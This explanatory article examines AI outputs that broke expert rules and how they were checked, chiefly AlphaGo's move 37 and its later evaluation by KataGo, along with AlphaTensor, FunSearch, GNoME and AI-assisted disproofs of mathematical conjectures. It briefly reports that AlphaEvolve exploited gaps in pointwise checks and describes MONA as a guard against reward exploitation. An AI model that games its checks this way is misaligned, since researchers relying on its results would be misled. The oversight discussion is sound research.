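# AI outputs that defied expert rules: AlphaGo's move 37, discovered algorithms and disputed materials predictions

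## The expert rules in question and how a machine's answer can be checked

Over the past decade, several artificial intelligence systems have produced answers that went against specialists' advice or expectations. In March 2016, AlphaGo, the company DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that a human player would hardly have considered, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). It was the 37th move of a game against the champion Lee Sedol. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor multiplied certain matrices (tables of numbers) in fewer steps than a 1969 method that nobody had improved on. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals, and chemists have argued about the list since.

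When a machine's answer breaks a rule that experts trust, sometimes the rule is wrong and sometimes the machine is. Telling which requires knowing what kind of rule it is, exactly what people claim about the answer, and how anyone has checked it.

### Judging without an answer key

How to check a machine's answer matters most where nobody knows the right one, as with a new position in Go or a compound that no chemist has made. Experts can still state what a right answer must look like, and researchers can score or filter the machine's outputs by those statements. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a neural network to detect and track objects without labelled examples, using constraints that any correct output should satisfy, some of them taken from known laws of physics. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned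 Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to questions too hard for any one expert. A specialist who cannot pick the right option can often rule out a wrong one, and with enough of these partial verdicts one can estimate a system's accuracy and train it further.

All of this works only if the answers that a rule marks "definitely wrong" really are wrong. One such rule is charge balance, the rule of thumb that the positive and negative charges in a compound should cancel out. According to *MatterGen* (2023), a paper on a program that generates crystal structures, only around 40% of newly discovered materials obey it, compared with more than 80% of the materials that chemists discovered a hundred years ago. A filter that required charge balance would therefore reject about 60% of the real materials that chemists now find. Filters of this kind can also accept bad answers, such as a losing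 Go move that follows every proverb.

How many right answers a filter discards has to be measured, and the share can be large. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) examined cases in which a language model seemed to have settled on an answer to a mathematics or science question, 2,849 of them right and 63 wrong. One filter, which needed no answer key, caught 93.9% of the wrong answers but discarded 39.0% of the right ones. It threw away about 1,100 right answers to remove 59 wrong ones. That filter used the course of the model's reasoning and no expert rules. A rule-based filter faces the same trade-off, and the right answers it discards are the ones that would have taught the experts something.

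*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a superhuman system will choose actions for reasons that people would not understand by default. If so, a judge who marks down whatever looks strange will mark down more good answers as the system improves. Some researchers deliberately accept this drawback. The training method in *MONA* (2025) stops a system from planning towards distant rewards on its own and instead rewards it for steps that a human overseer expects to be useful later. The system then tends to learn only strategies that make sense to the overseer, even where it could work out others. This makes it harder for the system to exploit flaws in its reward through a long chain of steps, but it also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot follow.

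### Advice, records, conjectures and proofs

An expert rule, or heuristic, is advice or an expectation that specialists draw from experience, without proof. People also use the word "rule" more loosely, for things that vary widely in strength.

The weakest kind of expert rule is plain advice. Go players say that stones on the fourth line from the edge of the board bring influence, stones on the third bring territory, and stones on the second bring only defeat. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. They write that most players would have rejected the idea instantly, yet AlphaGo went on to gain a winning advantage. This hardly refutes the saying, because advice about what usually works allows for exceptions. It is harder to find out whether a given game is one of them.

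A record is only the best result anyone has achieved so far. For decades, the record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices was 49 multiplications, which comes from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats AlphaTensor's 47 as the first improvement, though it holds only in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0). For ordinary numbers, the record is now 48. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a 47 as an open problem and says few people believe 48 is the minimum. Specialists may therefore already expect a record to be beaten, so a machine that beats it does not necessarily contradict anyone.

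Specialists who believe a conjecture are committed to a definite claim. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n* (in symbols, at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows). Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts thought the conjecture was true. It is false. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had found a counterexample.

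Belief in the conjecture had also shaped which results mathematicians looked for. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, thinks most human effort probably went into proving it. Timothy Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He at first misheard the news of the disproof as news of a proof and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world to it, a small example of how an error can go unnoticed when it matches what experts expect.

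A correct answer can break a conjecture but not a proven bound. For the unit distance problem, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of unit distances never exceeds a fixed multiple of *n*^(4/3). The new constructions, after a refinement by Will Sawin, reach about *n*^1.014, which breaks the conjecture but stays far below the bound. If the model had offered a construction with *n*^1.4 unit distances for arbitrarily large *n*, a reader could have rejected it without reading the argument.

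An exact symmetry is an equally strong check. Mirroring a chess position and swapping the two sides gives the same position in all but colour, so a program that rates the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one of them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds its tests from such rules, which a novice can use to check a program that no human can beat.

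### Correct, new and useful

People who announce a surprising output often claim that it is correct, new and useful. In mathematics, "useful" can mean that the result teaches specialists something, and in chemistry that somebody can make and use the compound. Checking one of these claims does not settle the others.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running a research system based on Google's Gemini model on 700 of Erdős's problems that Bloom's database marked as open. The system's own checker passed 212 responses, and human graders could determine whether 200 of those were correct.

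| Stage | Responses |
|---|---|
| Settled by human graders | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

Of the 63 answers, 50 were valid only for a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one, which left 13. The last number fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature, which they found harder than checking the mathematics. Their experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

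Once a proof has been checked, it stays proved, but nobody can establish for good that it is new, because someone may later find it in an old paper. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof by an AI system for which an experienced searcher found no earlier source, and acknowledges that one may still exist.

A result can be correct and new but still not useful. AlphaTensor reduced the rank of matrix multiplication schemes, which counts multiplications but not additions. Both take time on a real computer, so only timing a scheme of lower rank can show whether it runs faster.

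### Five kinds of verifier

A verifier is anything used to decide whether an output is right. The cases rely on five kinds, and much of the disagreement about these cases comes from using one kind to settle a question that only another could settle.

Exact calculation is the strongest check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates to 1939, held that a map defined by polynomials always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The counterexample was short enough for a single social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification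 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof-checking program Isabelle to confirm that the determinant is always −2 and that the map sends three different points to the same point. No inverse can send one point back to three, so the conjecture is false regardless of how the map was found or how many people believed the conjecture.

A written proof belongs in the same class, although mathematicians who check one by reading it can slip.

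A check by calculation can fail if the calculation is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI accepts whole numbers and fractions, but not decimals, in submissions to its 4×4 problem. A test that tolerated rounding errors could wrongly accept an approximate scheme as a record. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) cites one such scheme for 4×4 matrices, with only 46 multiplications. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a similar problem with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs. Where the researchers had replaced a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, with a check at separate points, the system sometimes exploited the gaps between them. Even a flawless calculation tests only the statement as written, which may not be the one intended, and 50 valid answers to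 Erdős's problems were worthless for this reason.

In games, we can check a machine's play by whether it wins. AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, a stone on the fifth line that, as DeepMind's David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), broke all the conventions of Go. But a win depends on the whole game, including the opponent's mistakes, and a strong player can win despite a poor move. Fluri and colleagues make this point about chess, where anyone can see who won but people cannot establish whether a superhuman program's individual moves were right. Many games will show that a program is strong, but not which of its odd moves made it so.

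One way to check a single move is to have a stronger program search ahead and estimate the chance of winning. This is much more specific than the game's result, but the estimate can be wrong. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays well above human level, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change the chances of winning. In 0.09% of them, about 180 positions, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master-level game, the engine's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played the engine's recommended move. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Because such errors are rare, a stronger program's estimate deserves a good deal of trust in ordinary positions, but a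 move famous for its strangeness may not come from one. A program could also pass these consistency tests and still give wrong estimates.

When the answer is a physical thing that nobody has yet made, researchers can check it by simulation. For crystals, the standard tool is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy. Researchers compare the result with the convex hull, the boundary formed by the lowest-energy known phases. A compound on or below the hull should not decompose into those phases, but chemists may still be unable to make it. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) gives the example of silica, the main ingredient of sand. One large database lists 21 silica structures within 0.01 electronvolts of the hull, too many for energy alone to identify the ones that will form. DFT in its usual form also requires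 exactly one whole atom on each site of the crystal, so it cannot represent disorder, in which different elements share the same kind of site. *MatterGen* notes that many real materials are disordered in this way, as alloys or solid solutions.

Laboratory measurement tests the material itself, but it reveals the arrangement of atoms only indirectly. In powder X-ray diffraction, a chemist records how a ground-up sample scatters X-rays and infers which crystal phases it contains. Chemists often do this by Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit shows that the model is compatible with the data, but another model may fit just as well. This is especially likely when two elements scatter X-rays almost alike, because an ordered crystal and a disordered one then give nearly the same pattern. The measurement also can't show whether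 somebody made the same compound decades ago.

### The main cases

The table lists the rule at stake in each case and the first verifier, though most cases had later ones too. FunSearch, which appears twice, is a DeepMind system that uses a language model to write short programs and keeps the ones that score best. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three values per coordinate in which no three lie on a line. Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible.

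| Year | Case | Rule broken | First verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo's move 37 | Go convention (advice) | Final outcome of the game |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor, 4×4 matrices modulo 2 | 49 multiplications (record) | Exact calculation |
| 2023 | FunSearch, cap sets | Largest known cap set in eight dimensions (record) | Exact calculation |
| 2023 | FunSearch, bin packing | Standard packing rules (advice) | Final outcome: containers used on test problems |
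| 2023 | GNoME's crystals | Chemists' sense of which elements combine stably (advice) | Simulation with DFT |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers | 49 multiplications (record) | Exact calculation |
| 2026 | OpenAI's model, unit distances | Erdős's bound of *n*^(1+o(1)) (conjecture) | Written proof, read by mathematicians |
| 2026 | Jacobian counterexample | Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions (conjecture) | Exact calculation |

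## March 2016: AlphaGo plays move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in a five-game match in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, for a prize of one million dollars. Lee expected to win in a landslide, and many researchers thought a program that could beat a top professional was still ten years away. AlphaGo won the first game and played move 37 about an hour into the second.

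### Why a shoulder hit on the fifth line looked wrong

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory means the empty points a player has securely surrounded. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them, and Baker and Fan note that nobody can measure it exactly.

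Players count the lines from the edge, so the outermost line is the first. Territory is easiest to make near the edge, because the edge serves as one of the walls. A row of stones on the third line holds the two lines of points beneath it fairly securely. A row on the fourth line has more effect on the centre but leaves an opponent more room to slip in underneath. This is the reason for the saying about territory on the third line and influence on the fourth.

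A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press the opponent down towards the edge. Typically the opponent then crawls along the side and collects territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. The usual target is a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth, and each stone the opponent adds along the side then has three points beneath it instead of two. The attacker therefore gives up 50% more territory in return for influence that may turn out to be useless.

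This was advice with known exceptions. On the day of the game, a player in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* recalled that the professional Takemiya had played as high as the sixth line when building a large centre, and had let opponents take territory on the fourth. The player thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move.

### The second game

AlphaGo played Black. After move 36, each side had 18 stones on the board. Lee had played that move on the fourth line of the right-hand side, in a largely open area, and AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit against the stone, on the fifth line.

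The English-language commentators, Michael Redmond and Chris Garlock, at first suspected that the stone was on the wrong point, which was possible because Aja Huang of DeepMind was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand. One commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Neither could tell whether it was good. In emeraldemon's thread, another player had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and wondered if it was move 37.

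Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 in October 2015 and had since advised its developers. He also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he kept calling it beautiful. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in his match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), that Redmond praised the beauty of the whole opening. By then AlphaGo had won, which made it harder to call the move a mistake.

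*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) gives a more specific reason to like move 37. At move 15, AlphaGo had threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, which players usually leave until much later and never do before extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added a stone there at move 29, and in Kierulf's reading the shoulder hit at move 37 made the whole sequence work, leaving Black with ten points of territory in that area. According to Fan's commentary, quoted in *Learning to Play*, AlphaGo found move 37 only after Lee had played move 36, which suggests that the move was not part of a long plan.

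According to the same commentary, Lee had gone out to smoke before AlphaGo played the move. This contradicts a popular version, in which he left to wash his face and recover from the shock, as one commentator supposed. Lee still seems to have been shocked by the move. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, he took more than 12 minutes to reply, and that was a tenth of his two hours for the game. He then pushed towards the centre instead of crawling along the side, a reply that the professional An Younggil called exquisite.

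The game lasted nearly five hours. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, but the American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee resigned after 211 moves. He was a few points behind and in his last period of overtime, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). At the press conference he called AlphaGo's play near-perfect and, Motherboard reported, said none of its moves had struck him as unreasonable.

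### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A game of Go lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. A computer could in principle solve Go by searching the whole tree, but it is far too large to search in practice, so a program has to decide which branches to examine and when to stop. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks for both decisions.

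The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online Go server, until it could estimate how likely such a player was to choose each move in a given position. These estimates are the prior probabilities. Dean notes that the network by itself won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

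DeepMind then had a copy of this network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it after each game to make winning choices more likely. This version won 85% of its games against Pachi. The search still used the human-trained network to suggest moves. DeepMind used the new version mainly to generate another 30 million games, then trained the value network on them.

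The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. It was trained to predict who wins when the self-trained network plays both sides, because nobody has data on the ideal measure, the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent. Its estimates therefore forecast the result of that network playing itself, not of a game against Lee.

AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out from a position to the end. The result gives another estimate of who is winning.

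AlphaGo combines these parts in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current board and follows the most promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position that needs evaluating. AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of that position with the result of a rollout, then uses the average to update the record of every move on the path. After many thousands of simulations, it plays the move it visited most often.

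### How the search can reach a very unlikely move

At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value estimate from the simulations that have tried the move. The rest is a bonus for exploring. *P* is the move's prior probability, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and *n* is the number of visits to this move. The constant *c* sets how heavily the bonus is weighted.

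For example, a move that humans almost never play might have a prior of 0.0001. If *c* = 5 and the move is untried (*n* = 0), its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √*N*. That comes to 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after 1,000,000.

Whether this is enough depends on how the other moves score. Suppose that values run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) and that an untried move starts at 0. The favourite has a prior of 0.4, receives 80% of the simulations and has an average value of 0.1, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Suppose also that no other move scores higher than the favourite.

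| Simulations so far | Score of the rare move, if still untried | Score of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 50,000 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.103 |

The search would first try the rare move after about 50,000 simulations. How soon it tried the move again would depend almost entirely on the value estimate. If the estimate were 0.3, the move's score would rise to about 0.36 and the search would keep returning to it. If the estimate were −0.1, the score would fall below zero and the search would not return to the move until about 660,000 simulations.

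Even with a good estimate, AlphaGo would not play the move immediately. The favourite has about 40,000 visits by this point, so the rare move needs about another 40,000 simulations to overtake it in visits, even if every one goes to the rare move. A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out, though time may run out first.

Kat Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) similarly argues that the actual move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. Because the rollout policy had learned from human games, Bailey attributes the high value to the value network, which was trained on self-play. Bailey concludes that AlphaGo could easily have played something else, because another training run might never have explored such moves, and even the same trained program might not have sampled this one during the game. Bailey inferred this from the published design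 and did not rerun the program, but the arithmetic above supports the conclusion by showing that the length of the search can determine whether the program seriously considers such a move.

### What the 1 in 10,000 measures

In its post after the match, Google gave DeepMind's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, "based on our data". Dean says the estimate came from the network that DeepMind had trained to imitate people.

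The number is thus a prior probability, a prediction of how often strong players on an online server would choose the move. It can't be a count, because no one else has probably faced this position. Researchers could test such figures only in bulk, by collecting many moves to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 and checking whether people play about one in 10,000 of them. The server's players were mostly amateurs, so the figure is not an estimate for professionals of Lee's class.

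Retellings have blurred what this probability means. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's current page on the program, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning humans. That wording could wrongly suggest that AlphaGo was unlikely to play it. AlphaGo plays the move that its search has visited most, so move 37 was its first choice by the end of the search. The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo used a separate value estimate for that, and DeepMind's public accounts of the match give a prior for move 37 but no value.

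### Game 4 and Lee's move 78

Lee lost the third game, and with it the match. The fourth game, played three days after the second, repeated its first 11 moves, and AlphaGo again reached a strong position. Commentators had begun to think that Lee was lost when, at move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre. Gu Li called it a divine move. Google put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37.

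AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, while estimating its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo then made a run of very bad moves until about move 101. It resigned after 180 moves, when its estimate had dropped below 20%. Silver cancelled the next day's activities so the team could look for a bug, as IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts. They found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, said the bug was that Lee had come up with an ingenious move.

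*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes AlphaGo's failure to recognise move 78 to its search, which is built to neglect lines that look irrelevant. This can happen because AlphaGo uses the same selection rule for the opponent's moves as for its own, and a position several moves ahead receives only a fraction of the simulations. In the illustrative example, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.05 in a position with 10,000 visits, so the search may never examine it. A program can therefore find a rare move of its own and still overlook an equally rare reply.

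Overlooking move 78 can't be the whole explanation, though. Even after the move was played, AlphaGo chose a poor reply and rated its chances of winning at 70%. It either missed what could follow or misjudged the positions it did examine. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected at the time that the search was at fault, but he had no analysis of AlphaGo's calculations.

A move's rarity is no evidence of its quality. People picked out the two famous moves because they were striking and because the players who made them won. Most moves that humans almost never play are bad. Before move 37, there were 325 empty points on the board. If strong players would choose one of five moves 99% of the time, the other 320 would share the remaining 1%, or about 1 in 32,000 each. On those assumed numbers, a typical terrible move is even rarer than move 37. AlphaGo's own late moves in the fourth game also looked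 strange to professionals, and they were errors.

### What winning the game showed about the move

Google DeepMind calls move 37 "pivotal" and credits it with helping AlphaGo win. The win alone does not show that the move helped. AlphaGo placed 106 stones in the second game, and the professionals who followed the game disagreed about which ones mattered and whether Lee had lost through his own mistakes.

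Yoo Changhyuk, commentating in Korean, thought that Lee had played safe and then lost through errors in overtime, long after move 37. Around move 150, another professional, Myungwan Kim, could find no mistake by Lee except perhaps a missed chance to start a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a stone. The British Go Association attributed Lee's defeat to the middle game in the centre, where the shoulder hit at move 37 may well have helped AlphaGo. An Younggil thought that control of the game had changed hands several times before the endgame, which would mean that any advantage AlphaGo gained at move 37 did not last. He reserved the word "brilliant" for AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159.

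AlphaGo also made an odd move in the fifth game and won. Redmond thought that this move, move 48, looked like a mistake similar to the one in the fourth game. Hassabis left open in the match diary whether it was an error or a creative new idea, but he also spoke of a "bad mistake" early in that game. Professionals thought that the sequence starting at move 48 had let Lee take the lead. If they were right, AlphaGo won despite the move, so victory alone does not prove that move 37 was good.

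Some of AlphaGo's strange moves were sound but not inspired. The program maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. At move 167 of the second game, it played what commentators took for a blatant mistake that gave Lee a realistic chance of winning. An suggested that moves like this might be better understood as declarations of victory. A player who judges moves by the points they gain will rate them poorly, but they may be sound for a program that is already ahead.

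AlphaGo's win was evidence against the harshest first reaction, that move 37 was a blunder. If the move had lost the game by force, Lee would have had a good chance of punishing it with more than 12 minutes to think. He didn't, and AlphaGo's position remained good enough to win.

AlphaGo beat Lee in four of their five games, so it probably judged positions better than the people who called the move a mistake. Its preference for the move is therefore also indirect evidence that the move was good. This evidence carries some weight, but it depends on AlphaGo's estimates, and in the fourth game AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 70% just as it was going wrong.

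Testing move 37 would require comparing it with the alternatives in the same position, ideally by playing each out many times between strong opponents. The match showed only one continuation. Later engines compared the moves by searching the position again. One of them, KataGo, would have made another exchange first and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

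## 2016 to 2026: How players and stronger programs judged the move

Right after the match, there was no stronger player to give a second opinion on move 37. The professionals disagreed about the game, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a 2016 essay, points out that only AlphaGo could check their opinions.

### DeepMind's commentaries

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on the five match games and on three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan Hui wrote them with two of China's top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, reports that they include assessments AlphaGo made during the games. These assessments show how AlphaGo rated its own moves, but they don't establish that the ratings were right. The best-known statement about its confidence in the second game, Hassabis's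 remark about the midway point, concerns a stage long after move 37.

The professionals' opinions are more independent, and some of their praise was modest. In one of the self-play games Fan describes in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Black made an unusual exchange of moves in a corner before setting up a standard opening. Gu and Zhou told Fan that the exchange was odd but lost nothing. Stronger programs later gave move 37 a similar evaluation.

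### KataGo's verdict

Most people who review Go games with a program now use KataGo, which is free, open source and developed mainly by David Wu. It learned by playing itself, without human games, and it estimates the final score as well as the chance of winning.

Based on AI Sensei's 2019 review, AlphaGo chose the right point for move 37 and was at most slightly off in its timing. In that review, KataGo would have made one other exchange first.

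Wu has since reported that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search. DeepMind's figure of 1 in 10,000 was an estimate of how often humans would play the move, while KataGo's prior reflects what its own search tends to choose after millions of games of self-play, so the two figures don't conflict. In the worked example for AlphaGo's search, it took about 50,000 simulations before the search tried a move with a prior of 0.0001. With a prior of 0.25 and the other numbers unchanged, the search would try the move on the second simulation, so KataGo doesn't need a deep search to find move 37.

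Wu doubts that brute calculation was the way to find move 37. The shapes that can follow it are fairly easy to foresee, and no sharp fight depends on it. It is harder to judge whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, and professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that they would be.

He also reports that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. If an engine judged perfectly, its evaluation would already be based on the player's best move, so any move could only keep the evaluation level or lower it. The flat evaluation therefore means that neither AlphaGo's move 37 nor Lee's reply worsened the position of the player who made it.

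Wu gave no exact winning chances and did not say how long KataGo had searched, but anyone can download the program and repeat the analysis. Together, his account and AI Sensei's review support calling move 37 a good move, and the commentators who suspected a mistake were wrong. But AlphaGo had other good moves available, and move 37 did not decide the game, although some retellings say it did.

### Rules that changed more

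Wu thinks other surprises from Go programs have affected professional play much more than move 37 did. One is the early 3-3 invasion. Players often open by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. An opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner at once, but in the textbook sequence the defender gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Players had long considered this a bad trade for the invader in the opening, when the wall has the most empty space to influence.

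AlphaGo invaded early anyway, but it left out the exchanges that normally finish the sequence. Baker and Fan explain that this leaves the corner a little less secure but gives the defender only moderate influence. The invader can still escape along the side or complete the sequence later, and an opponent who prevents one leaves the other available. The old advice may have been right about the textbook sequence, but it wrongly assumed that an invader had to play it to the end.

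Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Frank Lantz in 2026, thinks the wider lesson from the programs is that players can stop any standard pattern early if the rest of the board justifies it. Many players had expected to copy new patterns from the programs instead.

AlphaGo's six stones along the second line went against the proverb that this line brings only defeat. They strengthened White, as the proverb warns, but they also kept two parts of White's position separated. AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from above and below. Influence is worth little if the opponent can neutralise it, which the proverb does not account for.

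By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the new 3-3 invasion in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's variations in a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword. Zhou Ruiyang said players now felt "no move is impossible to play anymore". These examples show that professionals were willing to try AlphaGo's new moves in competition, but not how often those moves failed, because they come from an article DeepMind published to present AlphaGo's innovations.

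### What changed in human play

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. A human move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that KataGo rates three points below its own choice scores 97.

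Scores were comparatively flat for 66 years and rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from previously played sequences sooner. The team identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. Before strong programs arrived, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which cut the gap to roughly 0.09.

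Memorising the programs' moves may have helped players improve, but it can't account for the whole improvement. The researchers found that players also got better at the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60% of the total. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of openings are already new by move 21, which makes the right answers practically impossible to memorise. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

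A bigger difficulty is that professionals study with KataGo and similar programs, and KataGo is also used to score their moves. A player who copies one of KataGo's errors therefore scores as having improved. The size of the measured gain depends on how accurately KataGo evaluates moves.

The timing also leaves room for other causes. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves around the public release of a strong program and found the largest gains early in the game, where uncertainty is greatest. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that the average gain passed half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and that younger players improved considerably more. They also describe a natural experiment by Shin and other colleagues,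 in which Go players serving in the Korean army without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is stronger evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because both groups had heard about AlphaGo but only one could train with its successors.

One contributor to *AI Finds A Way* credits the programs' "creative moves" with making humans better players, but the evidence doesn't show that boldness was the reason. Shin and colleagues leave open whether playing new moves improved the quality of decisions. Players may have improved simply because they practised with stronger programs, which also corrected their ordinary mistakes.

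Over a longer period, the change in openings looks small. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing mainly on the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 20th century had transformed the opening. This is compatible with the findings on new moves, because players can improve move 12 without changing the first two.

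Beheim also points out that programs trained without human games came to favour many of the same openings as people. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports, from replays of 300 years of human games, that people increasingly chose the same moves as a self-taught program, with a steep rise from 2017. So human play was already heading in roughly the right direction before the programs corrected it.

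Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style that a list of openings would not show. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. For each position, they used KataGo to forecast who would finally own each point, then added a stone at random and recorded how the forecast changed, repeating this many times. They assigned strong links between groups of stones and contested areas whose forecasts changed together. Their measure of "tension", the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once.

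Professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than their predecessors, close to the level of the program Leela Zero. Tension began rising in about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo can't have started this rise, and the Go programs of 2008 probably didn't either, because they were much weaker than professionals. More tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce more of it than professional play does.

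### KataGo against exact answers

The later verdicts on move 37, the scores for human moves and the forecasts behind the measure of tension all came from KataGo, so they depend on its accuracy. Nobody can check that accuracy in most positions, because no program can calculate perfect play for them. The exception is a class of endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small independent areas, so an exact solver can work out each area and combine the results.

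*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network with a short search of 100 visits (positions examined) found a winning move in about 74% of them. It found one in 98% of 126 mostly easier positions from perfectly played games. With a search of 500 visits, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of the games it played out from such positions against a solver.

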